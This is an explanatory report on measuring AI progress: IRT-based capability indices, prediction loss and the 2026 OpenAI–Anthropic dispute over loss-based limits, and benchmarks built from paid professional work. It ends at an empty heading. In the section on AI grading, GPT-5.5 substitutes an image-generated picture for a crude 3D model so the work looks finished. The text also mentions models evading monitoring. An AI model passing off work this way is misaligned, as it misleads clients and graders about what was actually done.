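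## Composite scores and prediction loss

A time horizon describes performance on one family of tasks, mostly in software. A capability index is broader because it combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, without using any tasks. Capability indices and prediction loss give different pictures of progress in 2026, and late in the year OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether prediction loss should be used to set limits on new models.

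### One score from many benchmarks

A simple average is misleading when models have been tested on different benchmarks. A strong model tested only on difficult benchmarks can have a lower average than a weak one tested only on easy ones. Psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) to deal with the same problem in exams where pupils answer different questions.

Applied to AI, IRT gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. Together they predict the model's score, *s*:

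s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. METR uses the same S-shaped curve for time horizons, but bases difficulty on human working times instead of the models' own results.

The table shows the predictions for two imaginary models and two imaginary benchmarks.

| Model | Easy benchmark (D = 1, a = 2) | Hard benchmark (D = 3, a = 1) |
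|---|---|---|
| A (C = 2) | 88% | 27% |
| B (C = 4) | 99.8% | 73% |

Model B is much more capable than Model A, but it scores only 12 points higher on the easy benchmark, compared with 46 points higher on the hard one.

In practice researchers know the scores and have to work out everything else. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to all the known results. Once the benchmark's values are known, the formula can be turned round to find a new model's ability:

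C = D + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ a.

If a third model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 60 per cent, its ability is 3 + ln(1.5) ≈ 3.4, between those of A and B. It should score about 99 per cent on the easy benchmark.

The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are of little use. On the easy benchmark, raising a score from 99 to 99.5 per cent raises the estimated ability by 0.35. On the hard benchmark, a half-point gain near the middle of the range raises it by 0.02. A few wrongly marked answers could therefore greatly change a top model's estimate if the model had only taken easy tests, so an index needs a steady supply of harder ones.

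Using IRT for the index means assuming that a single ability explains a model's results on every benchmark. That is a rough approximation for a system like GPT-6 Astra, whose lead in mathematics did not extend to software engineering. Its estimated overall ability depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes. Nguyen and Fithian applied IRT more narrowly, to METR's individual tasks, where that assumption is easier to defend.

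### Three capability indices

Epoch AI used this method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), drawing on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the index can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. It also puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a reader can see which tests are too easy for a given model.

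The formula does not determine where that scale starts or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Epoch therefore fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores look like IQs but are unrelated to them, and a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130.

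Changes in the index are more informative than its level. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

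The trend for the best model can also hide differences between companies. A comment in the online thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Some people attribute that change to AI helping with AI research. The pseudonymous commenter suggests that Anthropic may instead have scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, though the data are too sparse to settle it.

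Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code to make its own index, AECI. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

Private benchmarks have the advantage that other developers cannot train their models on them, but outsiders also cannot check what they measure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. A graph of AECI scores was published, and dprkay redrew it in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). The graph's trend is 29 points a year, so the gap of about 1.6 points between two versions of what is probably the same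 model amounts to about three weeks of progress. When dprkay removed the trend lines or separated the models by size, a one-off jump followed by a smaller acceleration also fitted the points quite well.

Kinniment and colleagues describe the METR Capability Index (MCI) in their November update on public models. The update focuses on abilities that matter for AI research, whereas Epoch built ECI to track general capabilities. None of the three indices needs human participants, which makes them much cheaper to extend than a time horizon.

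### How prediction loss works

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. For a text of *T* tokens,

loss = −[ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_T)] ÷ T,

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of zero.

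Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 10 per cent. It then gives "like" 50 per cent and "chocolate" 5 per cent. Its loss on those three words is

(2.30 + 0.69 + 3.00) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.0.

If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 20 per cent, the loss would fall to about 1.5. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

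Good prediction is equivalent to good compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that a computer that has the model can store each token in about −log₂(*p*) bits, so likely tokens take up very little space. The three words in the example need about 9 bits, compared with 168 as ordinary text.

Predicting some tokens takes skill. A model can confidently predict what follows "17 × 24 =" only if it can multiply or has seen the answer before. But most tokens don't require such skill, which makes loss hard to interpret. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains one such sum, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 90 per cent. Its average loss per token on the document falls by ln(90) ÷ 1,000, or 0.0045. A model can therefore gain an important ability with almost no change in its loss, and the loss would not show which ability it had gained.

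### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss figures. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a program to compress a huge body of data. On this view, progress in compression is the key to understanding progress in AI.

OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table gives the values listed in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), along with the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming OpenAI averaged over tokens in the usual way.

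| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematics problems |

Pachocki expects more field-changing abilities to appear when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about half. But he does not know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them. The table links abilities to losses only in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

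Pachocki argues for using loss anyway because models quickly saturate benchmarks, while loss has remained the same kind of measurement for years and has kept falling as new abilities appeared. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No company would go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone, such as developing a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write down. The developers would then move on to the next limit.

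Pachocki's urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single company chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, too fast for safety work to keep up.

He acknowledges several weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.76 cannot be compared with a figure from Google. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.65, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would remove about an eighth. KIberblick also cites a January paper by Google DeepMind researchers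 showing that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the better one.

### Why loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

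The difference matters a great deal for Pachocki's forecast. Loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months at the recent rate, but in around three years at the earlier one.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for the sevenfold figure that doesn't require AI to have begun speeding up its own development. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this account, much of the sevenfold figure comes from how little loss fell before 2026. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year over the approximately four years from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, and the recent rate is less than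 three times that.

Anthropic's loss curve, published two weeks after OpenAI's, gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A general acceleration in AI research should not depend so much on one company's bad years. Still, both curves steepened, so OpenAI's recovery is probably not the whole explanation.

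The measurement may also have contributed. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that OpenAI's choice of code as the test text could exaggerate the recent fall, because newer models train more heavily on code. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the change is an artefact, but notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If a model's total error on a file is 900, its loss is 0.90 per token when the file is divided into 1,000 tokens, but 0.95 when it is divided into 950 longer ones. This could distort the comparison between the older models, but is less likely to explain a change in 2026.

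Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI found better methods or mainly used more compute.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly that it does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's index.

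| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

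Loss is still relevant despite these figures. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. Loss seems to be a reasonable guide when models have had similar training after pretraining, but a poor one otherwise. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's curve, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together even though they are almost three years apart and anyone who had used both would notice a difference in capability.

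Kaplan also argues that a company could change its models' loss without changing what they can do, by altering how it trains them or the format of the test text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could otherwise have any level of capability. A company facing a limit on loss would look for a less obvious way to change it.

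A limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica reports that Kaplan also warned that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

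Ivanov has estimated how much progress would continue if loss could fall no further. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of each one's pretrained version on text newer than its training data. A simple equation using only loss and release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the models' ECI scores. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52 per cent of the rate at which the best downloadable reasoning models improved overall, so a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The result was similar for loss on code, web pages and other text, which weakens Ord's concern about code.

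The estimate may still be too optimistic about a cap. All 19 are reasoning models, so Ivanov's data excludes the jump from GPT-4o to o3. That jump took less than a year and was worth more than three years of gains at his rate. A new technique could produce a similar jump. Developers would have a strong reason to look for such a technique if pretraining were not allowed, and Ivanov says he is unsure whether his result would apply in that case.

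Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not reflect gains from reasoning, and had proposed using other measurements alongside it. He and Kaplan therefore agree on more of the facts than the exchange might suggest, but they disagree about whether loss is good enough to be the main measure.

Neither ECI nor MCI shows a change of pace to match the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, although scores should have risen faster if better prediction makes models more capable. In a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need, so models that get better at using this text score higher even when loss stays the same.

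Suppose a company's models gain 16 index points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points come from better prediction and 14 from making better use of long reasoning. In the second, 10 come from prediction and 6 from reasoning. The index rises at a steady rate, but prediction loss falls much faster in the second year. In a preliminary note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports, METR says it thinks the balance between prediction and reasoning has shifted in roughly this way in OpenAI's models. Researchers could test the idea by limiting all models to the same amount of output. If METR is right, the rate at which scores improve under that limit should change in 2026.

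### Where people would score

Neither an index score nor a loss figure measures AI against people. Epoch set the ECI scale using two AI models, so no score on it represents human performance.

Researchers could give people the same benchmarks and calculate an ability for them, but the result would depend heavily on which benchmarks they used. Suppose a person took the two imaginary benchmarks from earlier and scored 60 per cent on the one that is easy for AI and 80 per cent on the one that is hard for it. The first score implies an ability of 1.2, which is lower than model A's, while the second implies 4.4, which is higher than model B's. Real results could easily look like this, since Kelly and colleagues found that people tended to do worst on the kinds of question that models did best on. When a benchmark's difficulty for machines is very different from its difficulty for people, no single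 number describes a person's ability well.

Language models predict text better than people do. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess English text one character at a time, from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. From the number of guesses needed, he estimated that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information once a reader has seen the previous hundred. In a 1978 study, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next character instead, and estimated about 1.3 bits. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 0.98 bits per character in 2019 on Wikipedia text using the same alphabet. The comparison is only approximate because the texts were different.

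*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people and models more directly. In one experiment, people guessed the next token of internet text, and the researchers counted how often they were right. Human perplexity was harder to measure, because nobody can assign probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people two candidates, one of which was the real next token, asked how likely each was, and estimated human perplexity from the answers. People did consistently worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a small model from 2020, in both experiments.

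If human level meant human prediction loss, AI would therefore have reached it years ago, when models still failed at simple arithmetic and lost track of short stories. A model can lower its prediction loss by learning many things that people have no reason to learn, such as how often writers choose "large" over "big" in a given kind of article. A person can understand a paragraph perfectly and still be bad at guessing its exact words. OpenAI's test would be even stranger for a person, since a good programmer can write code that works without being able to predict a colleague's variable names.

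Another approach is to leave people out altogether, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, scores an agent by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and *V* is the total reward it can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

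Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one scores

0.8 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.206.

An agent that earns 0.7 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one scores about 0.203, slightly less than the other agent, despite doing far better in the complex environment. The full definition includes infinitely many environments, and many more complex ones than simple ones, so complex environments matter more than in this example.

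No computer can calculate the full score, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every sequence of digits. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first sequence that only programs of at least a million bits can produce. But that short program would be far less than a million bits long, which is a contradiction.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length, since an environment that takes a few bits to describe in one language may take thousands in another. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that, with a suitable language, almost any agent that a computer can run, even a very stupid one, gets close to the maximum score. Universal intelligence doesn't require choosing which humans to compare with, but it still requires choosing a language.

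In 2011 Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a simplified intelligence test that could be run, sampling environments written in a very small programming language, and used it to compare simple learning programs. That same year Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a related test to people and to Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning program, and found that they scored about the same. The environments were small and abstract, so people could make little use of language or their other knowledge of the world.

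## Tests built from paid work

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether AI could do a particular person's work by giving it the kinds of assignment that professionals do for pay and judging the results as a client or manager would. These tests are more direct than a capability index or prediction loss, neither of which shows whether AI could do that work.

To build a test from paid work, researchers first decide which kinds of work to sample. For each job, they collect the client's brief, any files that came with it, and the work a professional produced. The AI gets the same brief and files, and people compare its result with the professional's. In one job, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The brief came with a photograph and a table of measurements, and the professional produced a 3D model and images.

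Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. The three tests make some of these choices differently, and their scores differ enormously.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wide range of American office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US economic output, then chose 44 occupations within them that have high total wages and consist mostly of computer work. People in those occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

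Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The comparison was not fully blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6 per cent of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. It was particularly strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Appearance affected the results, since GPT-5's score rose by five points when the researchers told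 it to check its files carefully, gave it some web access and submitted the best of four attempts.

By February 2026 the top score on GDPval was 74 per cent, from GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, launched in April, and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The results tables in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra leave out GDPval and give scores on other tests of work, such as 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

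These scores count ties as successes, so a model that matched the professionals would score a little above 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of its comparisons and tied 14 per cent. A model exactly as good as the professionals, with the same share of ties, would have won 43 per cent and scored 57 per cent.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing submissions, they rated about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic and judged 23 per cent better than the professional's work. The remaining submissions, roughly half, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

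### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real freelance projects instead of newly written tasks. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After checking 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, they kept 240, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and audio editing. The projects had taken professionals an average of 29 hours, but half took less than 11.5 hours.

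Three trained evaluators judge each result, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators are supposed to forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the professional's has similar ones. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

Evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is limited evidence of reliability because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. More reassuringly, the researchers reviewed every success themselves and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects.

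In October 2025 the best system, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5 per cent). In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8 per cent.

The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gave Fable 5's score as 15.80 per cent in late July, when Fable 5 was still the newest model on it, so the result predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026) on 6 July, give an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 of the projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the team could finish. Even if the model had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6 per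 cent.

With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 4.6 percentage points either way, far too small to account for the rise. Changes in the test conditions may account for some of it. The first systems had an hour per project and a budget of at most $30. The July models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised drafts. Their budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. However, Claude Opus 4.5 had already been given more time and software and scored only about 4 per cent, so most of the improvement since then probably came from better models.

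A score of 100 per cent would be well above human level, because a system would have to match or beat the original freelancer on every project. Another equally skilled freelancer would sometimes lose that comparison, though nobody has measured how often.

### APEX-Agents

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, built APEX-Agents to test AI on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals acted out 33 client projects, each lasting five to ten days (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides, and one member of each team played the client. The AI is given a task and the files they left behind, about 166 per project, many of them irrelevant to the task.

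The 480 tasks are shorter than those in the other two tests. Experts who had not seen the tasks before tried 96 of them and took an average of 1.37 hours per task. A typical short task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another.

An AI judge checks each answer against about four requirements, and the answer must meet all of them. Gemini 3 Flash led at first with 24.0 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.2 on 23.0. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30 per cent. Scores are comparable only under the same conditions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools AI uses for office work, ran the test with models' default reasoning settings. It warns against comparing its scores with those on the public leaderboard, which uses the maximum settings.

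The same model often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0 per cent of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0 per cent all eight times. An employer who can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one would care more about the second figure.

The answers are marked against requirements rather than a professional's work, so the scores do not show how AI compares with bankers or lawyers. Low scores are also partly by design, because task writers could try their drafts on leading models and make the tasks harder, much as contributors to Humanity's Last Exam did.

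### Letting AI mark the work

Human marking is expensive. GDPval needed 1,980 comparisons for each model, and each took an expert more than an hour on average. OpenAI therefore trained an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, so the grader seems almost as good as an expert.

But a grader can agree with people on most cases and still overestimate how often a model succeeds. The Center for AI Safety's grader, for example, overstated GPT-5.5's success rate on freelance projects by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3.

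In one bathroom redesign, for example, the client wanted realistic images of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, a kind of computer use that the AI workers were also bad at. As AI systems get better at producing work that looks finished, a judge that checks only how the work looks will make more mistakes of this kind.

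Automated marking works much better when the question is factual. The automated judge in APEX-Agents checks whether an answer contains a particular figure or conclusion, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5 per cent of 747 such checks. Design and animation are hard to reduce to a list of facts. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for their projects and found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

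### Near parity on one test, failure on another

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 | 480 |
| Where they come from | Experts, based on their own work | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts acting out client projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Success means | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a client | Meeting every listed requirement |
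| First top score | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Latest top score above | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 per cent of GDPval comparisons but on only 6.3 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests have similar standards for success, so most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work they include. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects more often involve images, sound, video or 3D models, which current AI systems handle less well than text.

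The choice of projects widens the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, and most legal work for privacy reasons. Their index therefore omits some of the freelance work that AI does best.

A freelance project also gives the AI more chances to spoil the result. Among early attempts, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 per cent and damaged or unusable files in 17.6 per cent. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Models did no worse on the longer projects in the index, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

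Neither score measures the share of all computer work that AI can do. A company that mainly writes reports would learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index.

### Why a high score would not mean a whole job

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as its scores on all three tests improve, but argue that even near-perfect scores would not show that AI could do a whole job. In each test, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. Real clients change their minds, leave things out and answer questions. An employee also has to know the company's policies and what colleagues are working on. APEX-Agents includes clutter and unfinished files to make the work more realistic, but its instructions are still complete.

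Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much complete instructions help by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42 per cent of their original length. They removed details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People would probably do worse too, but the researchers did not test them.

Brand and Burnham think AI with very high scores would change jobs the way coding tools have changed programming. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. This seems a fair reading of the tests, although it partly reflects what researchers can measure. Projects that involve many conversations are hard to repeat under identical conditions, so the tests leave them out whether or not AI could manage them.

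### What 60,000 evaluations found

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers far more kinds of work, but in less depth. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation and kept tasks involving text on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10 per cent of the time. This left more than 6,000 tasks. Workers with relevant experience gave over 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 models, based on how they thought a manager would react.

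Workers considered 60 per cent of the answers good enough to use without editing. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models available at the time rose from 60 per cent in spring 2024 to more than 70 per cent in summer 2025.

When a task took people ten times as long, the success rate dropped by only about 6.6 percentage points from the average of 60 per cent. METR found a much steeper fall on software tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across most text-based work, instead of suddenly mastering one group of tasks after another.

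When the line is this flat, the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. By the study's figures, raising the requirement from 60 to 70 per cent would make that length about 43 times shorter. The researchers estimate that the length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. They prefer to track the success rate itself, because a flat line can make a small improvement look like a huge gain in task length.

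The 60 per cent figure is not the share of all work that AI can take over, because the sample excludes physical tasks and any that GPT-4 classified as ones AI could not help with. Each prompt supplied all the necessary information, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening or editing files. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69.0 per cent, because the test covered only the written parts of those jobs. Legal work had the lowest, at 49.8 per cent.

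Mertens and colleagues project that AI will complete 88 to 97 per cent of tasks like these to a minimum standard by 2030. They describe this as the fast end of what is likely, because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace.

### When trying the AI first saves money

A low success rate can still be worthwhile if attempts are cheap. Suppose a client tries the AI first, checks the result and hires a freelancer only if it isn't good enough. If *c* is the cost of running the AI and checking its work, *p* is its chance of success and *H* is the freelancer's price, then

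expected cost = c + (1 − p) × H.

This is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer if

c < p × H.

The 240 freelance projects cost $143,991 in total, an average of $600. (Mazeika and colleagues also give an average of $632.60, which doesn't match their total.) At Fable 5's success rate,

0.158 × $600 ≈ $95.

Trying Fable 5 first therefore saves money only if running it and checking the result together cost less than about $95. An attempt that used its full $150 budget would lose money on average, even if checking were free. For Opus 4.8, the limit is $50, the same as its budget.

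The true limit may be lower, because the calculation assumes that AI is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones. In the first round of tests, the six projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, less than half the average. If the projects Fable 5 completed were similarly cheap, the limit would fall to about $45.

A client can raise the AI's success rate by choosing which projects to give it. If the AI succeeds on 60 per cent of simple data visualisations that normally cost $600, the client can spend up to $360 on each attempt without losing money on average. A failed draft may also save the freelancer some time, which the formula does not include.

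Checking is often the largest expense. Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula for GDPval, where a professional's work cost $361 on average and checking the AI's took 109 minutes, or $86. Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. With a success rate of 39 per cent, the expected cost was

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307,

a saving of 15 per cent. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time, so trying it first raised the cost to $402. The break-even success rate was about 24 per cent. At 85 per cent, the expected cost would be about $140 plus the cost of running the model, and $86 of that would go on checking.

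These savings assume that the person checking catches every serious mistake. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, which is nearly 2 per cent of everything it produced. If a reviewer missed one in ten of those mistakes and each cost the company $30,000, the expected loss per task would be

0.61 × 0.03 × 0.1 × $30,000 ≈ $55,

enough to wipe out GPT-5's saving.

### Could do the work, or has replaced someone

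All of these tests measure whether AI could do a piece of work under the conditions the researchers set, not whether it has replaced anyone. Mertens and colleagues make this distinction about their own results. AI that can do the work in a test may still not replace workers, because a company may find it expensive to give AI the information it needs, or regulations may prevent it.

The Remote Labor Index reports "dollars earned", the total of what clients or freelancers said the successfully completed projects were worth. Manus "earned" $1,720 in this sense, but nobody paid for its work. Professionals had finished every project before the AI tried it, so even a perfect score would not have taken a commission from any of them. Finding out whether clients now hire fewer freelancers requires data on actual hiring, such as that from OpenAI's research with Upwork.

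## Whether labour displacement can stand in for intelligence

Some people would rather judge AI by the labour market than by tests, because employers risk their own money when they decide whether a machine is good enough. They argue that if AI were as intelligent as people, employers would be using it to do people's jobs, so the number of workers it displaces should show how intelligent it has become.

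### The case for judging AI by jobs

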